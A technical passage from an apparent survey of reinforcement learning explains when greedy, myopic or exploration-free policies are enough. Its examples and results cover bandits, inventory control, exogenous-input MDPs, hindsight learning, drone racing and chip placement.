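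Penalising variance combines both difficulties. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. If its score is the mean total minus k times the variance, then for k above 2 the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. This requires remembering the first reward. The score also violates the independence axiom. At k = 3, the agent prefers a certain 2 to a certain 0, so independence requires it to prefer an even chance of 2 or 0 to a certain 0 as well. But that gamble has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores −2, and the agent would choose the certain 0. In this case it may well be better to drop the penalty than the axiom.

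The operator who wants to keep the chance of a ruinous month below one in a hundred needs both repairs. The state has to include the month's earnings so far, and the limit on that probability has to be a constraint.

### Goals about what remains possible

Some instructions concern what the agent could do, not what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express this by penalising entry into every state from which the agent cannot return. But the list of such states depends on the transition probabilities, so no single reward expresses the instruction in all environments. To write the list, a designer would already need to know much of what the agent was supposed to learn.

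## When acting greedily is enough

In reinforcement learning, acting greedily can mean taking the myopic action, which has the highest immediate reward, or always taking the action with the highest estimated Q-value and never exploring. These actions can differ. For example, an operator who follows correct Q-values repairs a Worn machine, although the myopic action is to run it. Acting myopically fails when actions have later consequences, while relying on estimated Q-values without exploring fails when the estimates are wrong and nothing corrects them.

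### When the highest immediate reward is right

In the Bellman optimality equation, an action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what may follow. If the agent's actions do not affect what comes next, the discounted value is the same for every action, so the action with the highest immediate reward also has the highest Q-value. This setting is called a contextual bandit, and some researchers also describe language model training this way.

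It is not enough that running the machine causes no wear. Suppose rust is to blame, so that a Good machine becomes Worn with probability 0.2 even if it stands idle. A repair still makes a Worn machine Good, so it is still the best action. Repairs have to lose their effect on tomorrow too, as they do when a hire firm delivers a different machine every morning. If 80% of its machines are Good, an average day of running earns 8.8, and all the days after today are worth 0.9 × 88, or 79.2, whatever the operator does now:

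| State | Q∗ of Run | Q∗ of Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 89.2 | 79.2 |
| Worn | 83.2 | 79.2 |

The differences, 10 and 4, are exactly today's earnings. The deliveries don't need to be independent. If Worn machines tended to arrive several days in a row, the choice would stay the same even though the values would change.

The myopic action can also be right when actions have some influence on future states, if that influence is weak enough. Suppose the operator owns the machine again, but a repair works only with probability q. Repairing a Worn machine is then better only if q is above about 0.21, and below that the operator should take the immediate reward of 4.

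### Problems that split into single periods

Operations researchers use "myopic" more broadly, for a policy that solves a separate one-period problem at each step. That problem may assign a value to the state that results from the action.

A shop buys an item for 5 and sells it for 8. Keeping an unsold item overnight costs 1, and daily demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10. Each morning the shop chooses a level to stock up to.

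1. If unsold items count for nothing, one more item gains 3 if it sells and loses 6 if it does not. It is worth buying if it sells with probability at least 2/3, so the shop stocks 4.
2. But an unsold item saves the shop from buying one tomorrow, so it really loses only 1. The probability then has to be only 1/4, and the shop stocks 8.

The first rule earns 9.6 a day on average. The second earns 12.8, the most any policy can earn, even though it accounts for nothing beyond the next morning. *The Finite Horizon Nonstationary Stochastic Inventory Problem* describes myopic inventory policies like this one, which order as if the shop could return leftover stock at the full purchase price. Such policies are optimal when demand is increasing over time. If demand is about to collapse, they order too much, because seven leftover items do not save seven purchases if customers want only two items the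 next day.

General conditions of this kind come from Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*. The reward must be a sum of one term for the state and one for the action, f(s) + g(a). The next state must depend on the action but not on the current state. The agent can then choose the action that maximises

g(a) + γ Σ P(s′ | a) f(s′)

at every step, because f(s) is already settled when it chooses. Finally, this action must still be available in every state it can lead to. The shop meets all three conditions if the action is the level it stocks up to. The two-state machine fails the first two, since running it earns more when it is Good and leads to different states depending on its condition.

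Such conditions are easy to state slightly too loosely. In *Optimal Policy for a Multi-Product, Dynamic, Nonstationary Inventory Problem* (1965), Veinott treated a much more general inventory problem, with several products and changing costs. He later acknowledged in *A Correction for “Optimal Policy for a Multiproduct Dynamic, Nonstationary Inventory Problem”* that two of the paper's theorems were false without a stronger hypothesis. In *A Note on “Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games”* (1985), Köchel showed by example that Sobel's conditions also needed strengthening to make myopic policies optimal from every initial state. The starting state can matter even in the shop, which cannot reduce its stock to 8 by ordering if it opens with 10 items.

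Portfolio selection is another example, and *On the Optimality of Myopic Policies in Sequential Decision Problems* includes it among its applications. An investor who values final wealth by its logarithm can maximise the expected logarithm of growth in each period separately, as long as the investor's trades do not affect later returns. This works because the logarithm of final wealth is the sum of the logarithms of growth in each period, plus a constant.

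### Diminishing returns

In other problems, a greedy choice may not be optimal but cannot be far from it. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) studied an agent that picks items one at a time and observes the state of each before picking the next. The agent might be placing sensors that sometimes fail or choosing medical tests.

Let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected gain from adding item e after the observations ψ. The problem is adaptive submodular if

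Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the observations in ψ and possibly more. In words, waiting never makes an item more valuable on average. If, in addition, no item has a negative expected gain, the policy that always picks the item with the largest expected gain achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best policy with the same number of picks.

The best policy's k picks could together add at most k times the largest gain now available from one pick, so each greedy pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best policy. After k picks, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is always below 1/e.

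For example, suppose an agent can place two of three sensors to watch six squares arranged in two rows of three. Sensor A covers two squares in each row, B covers the top row, and C covers the bottom row. Each sensor works with probability 0.8.

1. The greedy policy places A first, for an expected 3.2 squares. If A works, B or C adds 0.8 on average, and if A fails, either adds 2.4. The expected total is 4.32.
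2. The best policy places B first. If B works, it adds C, and otherwise it tries A. The expected total is 4.96.

The greedy policy gets 87% of the best value here, above the 75% guaranteed for two picks. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 63% for every number of picks. Even if each pick offers as little as half the largest available gain, the greedy policy is guaranteed 39% of the best value.

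The condition rules out items that are worth more together than apart. A key and a locked chest are each worthless alone, so a greedy agent has no reason to pick up either. Golovin and Krause also point out that their framework does not directly cover actions that change the hidden states, as actions in a general POMDP do. A repair raises both problems, since it changes the machine's state and is useful only if the machine is run afterwards.

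### Learning without exploring

The probabilities in the sensor example were known. When they are unknown, a greedy learner has to estimate them, and it may stop collecting the data that would correct a mistake. Suppose a doctor has two drugs, one that cures 60% of patients and one that cures 50%. The doctor tries each once and from then on gives whichever has the better record. With probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, the better drug fails and the worse one succeeds. The better drug's average is then zero and the worse drug's average always stays above zero, so the doctor never returns to the better drug.

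Differences between patients can prevent this. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, assumed that each treatment's expected reward is a weighted sum of a patient's measurements X, with unknown weights. The greedy learner estimates the weights by ordinary regression and gives each patient the treatment with the higher prediction. Their condition, covariate diversity, is that for every vector u,

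the smallest eigenvalue of E[ X Xᵀ · 1(Xᵀu ≥ 0) ] is at least λ₀ > 0

The factor 1(Xᵀu ≥ 0) keeps only the patients on one side of a dividing line through the origin. When there are two treatments, any pair of estimates defines such a line, with one treatment given on each side. The condition guarantees that both sides always contain patients, and that those patients vary in every direction needed to fit the regression. Both sets of estimates therefore converge, even though the doctor never gives anyone a treatment that looks worse.

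Bastani and colleagues proved that the regret of greedy learning grows only like log T when there are two treatments and a further standard condition holds on how many patients lie close to the true dividing line. No algorithm can achieve a slower rate. With three or more treatments, greedy learning may assign no patients to one of them because of its estimates, so the proof does not apply, and greedy learning succeeds only with some probability.

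Covariate diversity is a stricter condition than it sounds. It holds when the model uses one measurement per patient, spread evenly from −1 to 1, because any estimate then favours one treatment for patients above zero and the other for patients below, and both treatments keep getting patients. But if the model also includes a constant term for each treatment's average effect, an estimate can favour one treatment for everybody, and the condition fails. It also fails when the model is a table with a separate entry for each type of patient, where results from one type give no information about another.

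When the condition holds, exploring may gain very little. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that the greedy algorithm almost matches the best regret rate that any algorithm can achieve on the same problem, averaged over a prior. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2018 empirical comparison by Bietti and others, in which greedy learning had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets.

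A doctor who does not know whether patients are varied enough for a greedy algorithm can use Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm. It starts greedily and keeps checking whether the patients given each treatment are diverse enough for that treatment's estimates to converge at the best rate. If they are not, it switches to a standard algorithm that explores. Greedy-First achieves the log T rate for any number of treatments, even without covariate diversity, and probably never explores if that diversity is present. Avoiding exploration matters in medicine because exploring means giving a patient a treatment the doctor believes is worse.

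All of this depends on variety that doesn't come from the learner's own choices. The next patient is different no matter what the doctor prescribed to the last one. Outside randomness can also help a greedy learner in some problems with many steps, such as managing stock. The operator who never repairs has no such variety, because after the first breakdown he finds the machine Worn every morning.

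### When nobody knows whether actions matter

An engineer building a shop's recommendation system may not know whether a recommendation changes what the customer wants later. Treating the problem as a bandit ignores any such effect, while treating it as an MDP may waste data on learning about effects that don't exist. The engineer can check directly by comparing how often each next state follows each action, but this requires enough data on every action.

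*Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs* (Zanette and Brunskill, 2018) presents an algorithm that adapts to bandit structure without testing for it. Like UCRL2, it acts on optimistic estimates, adding a bonus to each value to allow for uncertainty about the next state. The bonus shrinks when the estimated values of the possible next states are close together. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and episodes last H steps, those values can differ by up to H in an MDP, because one mistake can lead to a long run of bad states. In a bandit, a mistake affects only the current reward, so the true values differ by at most 1. Every context keeps recurring, so the estimates converge and the bonuses shrink.

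The main term of the regret bound is therefore √(SAT) in a bandit, compared with H√(SAT) in a general MDP. The bandit rate is the best possible up to logarithms. The improvement can take a long time to appear, because the bandit bound also has large terms that do not grow with T. With ten equally likely contexts, five actions and ten-step episodes, the bandit bound falls below the general one only after about 29 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. An engineer who has good reason to believe that actions have no later effect should still build that assumption into the model.

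### Problems that need little lookahead

Many problems fall between bandits and those that require a full plan: actions have lasting consequences, but crude estimates of those consequences are enough to choose well. For example, if an operator tosses a coin every day to decide between Run and Repair, the Q-values for a Worn machine are 41.0 for running it today and 41.2 for repairing it. The greedy choice is Repair, which is also the optimal action, even though these values assume that every later decision is random.

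Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, checked how common this is. They took 155 deterministic problems from popular benchmarks: 67 from Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games and 33 small grid worlds. They listed every state of each, sometimes tens of millions, and shortened some of the games to make this possible. They then calculated the Q-values of a policy that acts at random and asked whether taking the action with the highest one was optimal everywhere. They also trained PPO on each problem for five million steps:

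| Acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal (104 problems) | 80 | 24 |
| Not optimal (51 problems) | 15 | 36 |

PPO thus solved 77% of the first group and 29% of the second. The random policy's Q-values include all later rewards, so this doesn't mean that the myopic action would have been enough. For the Worn machine, the action with the best Q-value is the opposite of the myopic action.

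Sometimes random actions reach a reward too rarely to show what an action is worth. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or start across a bridge with a reward of 5 at the far end. The bridge has three steps, each with two actions, one that continues across and one that ends the game with nothing. Random actions get across one time in eight, so the bridge looks worth 0.625 and the greedy agent takes the 1. If the agent instead values the bridge by assuming the right action at the first step and random actions after that, it gets 1.25 and makes the right choice.

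Laidlaw and colleagues built this kind of lookahead into an algorithm called GORP, for "greedy over random policy":

1. From the start, try every sequence of k actions. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Do this m times per sequence.
2. Average the total rewards for each sequence.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence permanently.
4. Replay the actions kept so far and repeat the procedure from the state they lead to, until there is an action for every step.

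With k = 1, GORP acts greedily on estimates of the random policy's Q-values. The bridge needs k = 2. In an episode of T steps with A actions, the algorithm uses T² · Aᵏ · m steps of experience in total. The effective horizon combines the two parameters in one number:

H = minₖ (k + log_A mₖ)

Here mₖ is the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The experience GORP needs is then T² · Aᴴ, whereas the worst case for any algorithm grows like Aᵀ.

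Three versions of a ten-step game with two actions show what H measures. If only one sequence of ten actions wins a point, the right first action followed by random ones wins once in 512 attempts, so GORP needs hundreds of attempts to identify that action, and H is close to 10. If each right action earns a point until the first mistake, one attempt is enough to tell which first action is right, and H is about 1. If the agent receives the same points only at the end, H does not change, because the random actions continue to the end. A problem is therefore hard when random behaviour rarely reveals which action is better, not simply because the reward is delayed.

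For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, H is at most 10.2. That gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with over 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

Across the problems that PPO solved, the bound based on H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier bound. The bound based on H was also 86% accurate at predicting whether PPO would succeed. It was worse at predicting how extra intermediate rewards would change the training time, with a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The earlier bound had a correlation of 0.70 for DQN.

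Calculating the measure requires a full table of the problem, which nobody has for most real tasks, so it is more useful for explaining results than for choosing a method in advance. It also ignores generalisation, the agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar states. Game designers usually let beginners earn some points even when they play badly, so the share of two thirds may not hold outside benchmarks.

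### Adding chance

GORP produces a fixed list of actions, so it doesn't work when the same actions can lead to different states. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness to the same 155 problems by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values still got at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible return to the highest.

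Their new algorithm, SQIRL, explores at random like GORP. But instead of averaging many attempts from one state, it trains a neural network to predict the random policy's Q-values across all the states it meets. It then applies up to four rounds of value iteration to those predictions and acts greedily on the result. The numbers of problems solved were as follows:

| Algorithm | Solved, out of 155 |
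|---|---|
| PPO | 96 |
| DQN | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
| GORP | 26 |

SQIRL solved 85% of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed to solve. On six full-length Atari games, it scored higher than both in three and lower than both in two. The comparison somewhat favors SQIRL because its settings were tuned separately for each problem. It is also intended as a tool for understanding deep RL, not a practical rival. Still, SQIRL solved nearly as many problems as DQN without any clever exploration and while looking at most five steps ahead. This suggests that much of deep RL's success on these benchmarks comes from problems that need little lookahead.

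### What one greedy step can miss

Many RL algorithms improve a policy by repeatedly acting greedily on its Q-values. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which one such step falls far short of the best change. It has a single state with three actions, and γ = 0.9. The current policy always chooses to stop, which gives no reward, so its value is 0.

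| Action | Reward | What follows | Q-value under the current policy | Value if always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for nothing | 0 | The end | 0 | 0 |
| Stop with a prize | 10 | The end | 10 | 10 |
| Continue | 9 | The same state | 9 | 90 |

The greedy step chooses the prize and gets 10 once, although continuing would earn 9 at every step. The Q-value of continuing is only 9 because it is calculated for an agent that returns to its old policy and stops with no reward next time, even though the greedy step is about to change what the agent does in that state.

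A second greedy step corrects this. The new policy has a value of 10, so continuing now has a Q-value of 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, and the agent switches to it. Starting from the random policy would have taken only one step, because that policy sometimes continues, which gives continuing a Q-value of about 17. The example therefore shows the risk of stopping after one improvement, or of starting from a policy that never does anything useful, rather than a flaw in greedy improvement itself.

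The loss arises because the agent can return to the state. If the agent cannot return, Oren and colleagues prove that the greedy step is the best change to the policy in that state. When the agent may change its policy in several states at once, finding the best change requires solving a smaller MDP built from those states, which generally takes planning.

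## When the dynamics are known or can be learned without exploring

Trial and error is an inefficient way to discover something the agent could calculate. An operator who knows the payments, and knows that repairs work, needs no trials to decide whether to repair a Worn machine, even without knowing how often a Good machine wears out. If a Good machine wore out every time it ran, a Worn machine would still be worth 47.4 with repairs and only 40 without them. A lower chance of wear makes repairs more valuable, so repair is the right action whatever that chance is.

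### Planning with a model

The unknown parts of a model usually matter more than the known ones. A shop, for example, knows its prices and storage costs but not tomorrow's demand. A common approach, called predict-then-optimise, is to estimate the unknown probabilities from data and then compute the policy that would be best if the estimates were correct. Dynamic programming can compute this policy if there are few enough states.

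If there are too many states for a table, model predictive control (MPC) plans only from the state the agent is in. As Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, describe it, the controller repeats three steps:

1. Use the model to find the cheapest sequence of actions over a limited number of future steps, within limits such as a motor's maximum thrust.
2. Carry out only the first action.
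3. Observe the new state and plan again.

For the two-state machine, planning two days ahead is enough to choose repair. The operator replans before the plan's last day, because on that day the old plan would leave a Worn machine unrepaired. MPC usually treats the model as deterministic and relies on frequent replanning and cautious assumptions to correct for the model's errors.

RL can still be used when a model is available, because the algorithm can run its trials in a simulator, where mistakes waste only computing time. In the comparisons below, RL nearly always had such a simulator, so they mostly test which method makes better use of a model.

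### When the only unknown is an outside input

In an exogenous MDP, the state has two parts: a controlled part x, such as the stock in a warehouse, and an outside input ξ, such as demand. At step h the agent takes action aₕ, and then

ξₕ₊₁ is drawn from P(· | ξₕ)

xₕ₊₁ = f(xₕ, aₕ, ξₕ₊₁)

The reward is r(xₕ, aₕ, ξₕ). The agent knows f and r but not P. P does not depend on the stock or the order, so the agent cannot influence demand. But unlike in a contextual bandit, today's action affects tomorrow's situation through x, so planning ahead can help.

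*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cloud company that assigns customers' virtual machines to physical servers. A bad assignment wastes capacity that later requests could have used, but to a first approximation it doesn't change what customers request.

The shop in the previous section, which buys an item for 5, sells it for 8 and pays 1 to keep an unsold item overnight, shows why this structure helps. Suppose it opens with nothing in stock and four customers come. Once the shop knows that, it can calculate the result of any order it could have placed:

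| Items ordered | Sold | Left over | Cash for the day | Cash plus leftovers at 5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | −12 | 8 |

Ordinary Q-learning would update only the entry for the order it placed. A learner that knows f and r can use each day's data to calculate what every possible order would have led to, so it has no reason to place an order just to see what happens.

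The simplest such learner, follow-the-leader, chooses the option with the best average so far. After three days with demand of 4, 9 and 3, it chooses a stock level of 9. If demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, stocking 9 earns 12.6 a day on average, while the best level, 8, earns 12.8.

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, state the general bound for one-step problems. With A options, the expected loss in round k is at most

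σ √(2 log A / (k − 1))

where σ measures how much rewards vary and is at most 1/2 if they lie between 0 and 1. After 100 observed days, the bound is about 0.11 for ten options and 0.19 for a thousand. Over K rounds, the total loss grows like √(K log A). A learner that sees only the reward of its own choice faces a worst case of order √(KA), because it has to try the options separately.

### Why greedy planning can be enough

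Over several steps, follow-the-leader would have to compare whole policies. With ten stock levels, ten order sizes, ten demand levels and ten days, there are up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Liang and colleagues therefore analysed a version of predict-then-optimise:

1. Count how often each value of the outside input has followed each other value, and turn the counts into estimated probabilities.
2. Work backwards from the last step to find the best policy under these estimates.
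3. Follow that policy for an episode, add the new observations to the counts and repeat.

The algorithm never experiments and adds no bonus for uncertainty. With high probability, its regret after K episodes is at most of order

H² · |Ξ| · √K

up to logarithms, where H is the number of steps in an episode and |Ξ| is the number of values the outside input can take. The numbers of stock levels and actions do not appear. With ten steps, ten demand levels, a thousand stock levels and a thousand order sizes, this is 1,000√K, ignoring constants. The bound of H√(SAT) for general MDPs gives 100,000√K.

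Liang and colleagues could not follow the proof for UCRL2, which relies on optimistic estimates. They also had to account for the states that the optimal policy would have reached, which the learner never sees. They solved this by hypothetically running the optimal policy against the same sequence of outside inputs. The estimation errors along this hypothetical path depend only on how often each input value has occurred, which the learner's actions do not affect.

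A second algorithm handles continuous stock levels. It estimates values at a fixed set of levels, measured just after the agent acts and before the next input, and uses a linear formula for the levels in between. If the true values don't fit the formula, the bound has an extra term proportional to the number of episodes.

In simulations, the first algorithm had lower regret than an optimistic version of itself on a problem with five controlled states, five input values and three actions. The second beat its optimistic version at buying and selling stored goods as prices changed. All four algorithms were given f and r, so these tests show that optimism was unnecessary on these two problems. They do not compare pure exploitation with RL methods that lack the model.

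Liang and colleagues also proved that for every algorithm that only exploits, there is an MDP with unknown f or unknown r on which its regret grows in proportion to time. This can happen when an operator doesn't know what a repair does and never tries one. The theorem shows that no such algorithm succeeds on every problem without the exogenous structure, which is weaker than their conclusion that pure exploitation requires that structure. Greedy learning can still work on some problems without it, such as Bastani and colleagues' treatment problem, where the rewards were unknown but the patients varied enough.

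### When empty shelves hide demand

Real shops often see only sales, which equal the smaller of demand and stock. A shop that stocks four units and sells out cannot tell whether four customers came or ten. Its order then affects what it learns from a day, so the argument against exploration fails.

Suppose the shop starts by stocking 4 and treats sales as demand. Its records show a demand of 4 on 70% of days and never more, so the best level for the recorded demand is 4. The shop keeps stocking 4 and earns 9.6 a day instead of 12.8. To discover the unrecorded demand, it would have to explore by stocking more than its records justify.

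Online retailers can estimate how many more units they would have sold if a product had not run out. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) does this using page views at Amazon. If 4% of views lead to a sale while a product is in stock, and 50 people view it after it sells out, the method adds two units to that period's demand. Alibaba extrapolates from the time of day the stock ran out.

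With the demand filled in, a retailer can replay its records to test any ordering policy. For N independent products and M candidate policies, Madeka and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated average value of every policy is within

T (R_max − R_min) √(log(2M/δ) / (2N))

of the truth, where T is the number of periods and the rewards lie between R_min and R_max. With 80,000 products, a million policies and δ = 0.05, the error is about 1% of the largest possible range. Errors in the reconstructed demand add a further term, which more products do not reduce. Independence is also doubtful, since a holiday or a recession affects many products at once.

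### Learning from hindsight

Predict-then-optimise depends on forecasts, which are poor when the outside input fluctuates a great deal. Model-free RL needs no forecast but, as Sinclair and colleagues point out, has to learn by trial and error that its actions never affect the input. Their alternative, hindsight learning, works as follows:

1. Take a recorded sequence of inputs, such as a day's requests for virtual machines.
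2. For each action in a given state, calculate the best total that a planner could still achieve if it could see the rest of the sequence.
3. Train a policy to prefer the actions with the best average score across sequences. In use, the policy sees only the past.

In their example, a sailor picks a route before knowing the wind. Route 1 takes 100 units of time in an east wind and 50 in a west wind, while route 2 takes 1 and 51. The wind is westerly with probability 0.51, so route 1 is usually faster, but only by 1 unit. Copying the choice that is usually faster would be a mistake, because route 1 takes 74.5 units on average and route 2 takes 26.5. Each recorded wind gives the travel time for both routes.

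The scores are flawed because they assume knowledge the agent will not have. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 6 or bet on a coin toss, receiving 10 if it wins and nothing if it loses. A planner given the result in advance always wins, so it scores the bet at 10, but the agent would win only half the time and average 5. Sinclair and colleagues call this error hindsight bias. They proved that the loss it causes stays constant in some packing problems, however long they run, but grows in proportion to time in other problems.

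In the experiments, RL and hindsight learning had the same records and simulator, but only hindsight learning had the planner. One task was to fill six places from ten candidates who arrive one at a time. The best possible policy scores 5.09. After training on a single recorded sequence, hindsight learning scored 4.98 and Q-learning scored 3.81, no better than accepting the first six candidates. With 100 candidates and 60 places, the scores were much closer, at 48.65 for hindsight learning and 48.10 for Q-learning.

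They also simulated the assignment of virtual machines to 80 servers. The better of two hindsight methods needed 4.33 fewer active servers on average than best fit, a standard rule that picks the server with the least capacity to spare. Three standard RL algorithms needed at least 0.5 more servers than best fit. On 44 days of real requests in five larger clusters, hindsight learning saved between 0.02 and 3.20 servers, and the gain was statistically significant in three clusters. RL did worse than best fit in four of the five.

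### Deep RL against inventory rules

Deep RL, which uses neural networks, has had mixed results on inventory problems. In *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?*, Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues (2022) tested A3C, an algorithm in which several copies of an agent learn in parallel. In six small problems with lost sales, they could calculate the optimal cost. The rival rules had access to the demand distribution, and A3C learned in a simulator that used the same one.

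| Method | Cost above the optimum |
|---|---|
| Same order every period | 11.4% to 68.6% |
| Order up to a target level | 3.8% to 9.9% |
| A3C | 3.0% to 6.7% |
| Minimise costs over the first two periods the order can affect | 0.2% to 1.9% |
| Order up to a target level, but never more than a cap | 0.2% to 1.5% |

A3C also needed far more computation. The researchers tried about 250 settings for each problem, and each setting took roughly 24 hours of processor time, whereas the simple rules took seconds or minutes to tune. A3C beat the three simple rules when orders took much longer to arrive. Mean demand was 5, and A3C had learned to alternate between ordering 4 and 5. The researchers then wrote a rule that chose between 4 and 5 at random, and it did equally well.

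Real retailers do not know the demand distribution. Madeka and colleagues trained several methods on two years of data from Amazon and tested them on 19 later weeks. The rules received demand forecasts from a neural network, while the learners received past demand, page views, prices and other data directly. These are the rewards as a share of what a planner with knowledge of the future would have earned, when all methods took over the same stock:

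| Method | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Newsvendor rule (balances the costs of ordering too much and too little) | 65% |
| A3C | 71% |
| Newsvendor rule adjusted for delivery times | 74% |
| Random search over a network's weights | 78% |
| DirectBackprop | 79% |

DirectBackprop uses the known stock equations to calculate how the total reward would change if each order were slightly larger, then updates the network accordingly, so it does not have to try random orders. It performed best and made the most direct use of the model. A3C, which had to learn from trials in the simulator, performed worse than an adjusted rule.

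In a randomised trial with 10,000 products over 26 weeks, Madeka and colleagues found that DirectBackprop held about 12% less stock than Amazon's existing newsvendor system, with no significant change in revenue. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to classical problems, including perishable goods and a choice of two suppliers. Their learner used only historical records that a firm would have in practice and was not given the demand distribution.

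At Alibaba, ordinary deep RL outperformed this kind of method, but only with help from inventory theory. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared DirectBackprop's approach with DDPG, which trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to choose actions. Both could replay the same demand records through the stock equations. DDPG did much worse when its network chose order quantities directly. The researchers then had the network set a target stock level, calculated from past and forecast demand, and ordered the difference. This reduced the share of days that ended with empty shelves by 10.1 percentage points and the average time in stock by 6.1 days, and made DDPG the better method.

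By October 2025 the system was ordering all the products that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall. For imported products, Xie and colleagues estimated that it cut the average time in stock by one day compared with a simulation of the old system, with no clear change in stockouts. An earlier pilot had shown a reduction of 9.5 days, but Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems, and some of those products might have improved anyway. The live results also don't isolate the benefit of RL, because the old system combined predict-then-optimise with earlier deep RL, and both used recent demand data.

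### Racing drones

Song and colleagues compared RL with two forms of optimal control on a drone racing track. Trajectory tracking spends hours calculating the fastest possible flight in advance, then uses MPC to follow it. Contouring control also follows a planned path but decides during the flight how fast to go. All three methods had the same simple model of the drone. The table gives average lap times and the share of successful flights:

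| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| More realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Even the first test included a delay and random changes in thrust and drag. RL was slightly slower in that test but never crashed, and it adapted much better to conditions the model left out.

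The researchers attribute RL's advantage to a better objective rather than better optimisation. When they trained RL to follow the precalculated flight, MPC followed it more closely, and both failed in the realistic simulation. RL did well when it was rewarded for progress towards the next gate and penalised for collisions. The fastest planned flight uses all the available thrust, so a drone that falls behind has none left to catch up. A drone rewarded for progress has no fixed schedule to keep, and it learned to leave more room at the gates. Standard optimal control could not optimise this reward directly because of the reward's mathematical form.

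RL had one other advantage in the main comparison, because its training could include random variations of the model. This doesn't fully explain RL's better performance, since Song and colleagues found that RL with the progress reward passed every gate in the realistic simulation even without such training. Trajectory tracking with a lower limit on thrust would be preferable if avoiding crashes mattered much more than speed, since in earlier work it completed all its real flights, at 6.12 seconds a lap.

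*Race to Recovery* (2026) describes another racing result, in which an RL policy achieved superhuman lap times in the video game Gran Turismo. The reward was progress along the centre of the track, with a penalty for hitting walls, which is essentially the objective of contouring control. RL optimised this objective directly instead of through a planner, so RL's advantage in racing may not come only from using a new objective.

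## Direct search over whole solutions and policies

In some problems, such as arranging components on a chip or finding a formula with fewer multiplications, a program can calculate exactly what each choice does, and only the finished object gets a score. Researchers sometimes describe such a problem as an MDP because a program can build the object piece by piece. But a program can also search directly over finished objects, and in ordinary control problems it can search over whole policies in the same way.

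### Building a solution piece by piece

Suppose an engineer has to put four components, A, B, C and D, into four slots in a row. Two wires connect A to B, two connect C to D, and one connects C to a terminal one space to the left of the first slot. The engineer wants to minimize the total length of the wires. The order C D A B gives a total length of 5, and no other order gives a shorter one.

In the MDP version, the state is the partly filled row and the action is the slot for the next component. The reward is 0 until the row is full, then minus the cost. The state is visible and complete, the rules are fixed and known, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time, so the guarantees for finite MDPs apply. But the engineer invented the steps, since nothing in the problem happens in a particular order.

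*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to Google's TPU AI processors. The method, now known as AlphaChip, places macros, the large components of a chip block, one at a time on a grid. Other software then places the millions of small logic gates. The agent receives a reward only after both stages, equal to minus a weighted sum of estimated wire length, congestion and density. The researchers regard the problem as a contextual bandit, but they recast it as an MDP to make constraints easier to enforce. Before each step, the program rules out every position that would make part of the chip too dense.

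Placing one cluster of components at a time also makes each choice smaller. There are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to arrange 1,000 clusters on a grid with 1,000 cells, but at most 1,000 possible positions at each step.

A program can also reward partial solutions. According to *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026), AlphaChip needs a lot of experience because it gets no reward until it places the last macro. A later method, MaskPlace, trains more steadily because it penalizes each step for the wire it adds. If a program builds C D A B by placing A, B, C and D in that order, the rewards are 0, −2, −1 and −2, which add up to the same −5. But A's reward is 0 in every slot, so the agent still has to learn from later rewards that it should keep the left-hand slots free.

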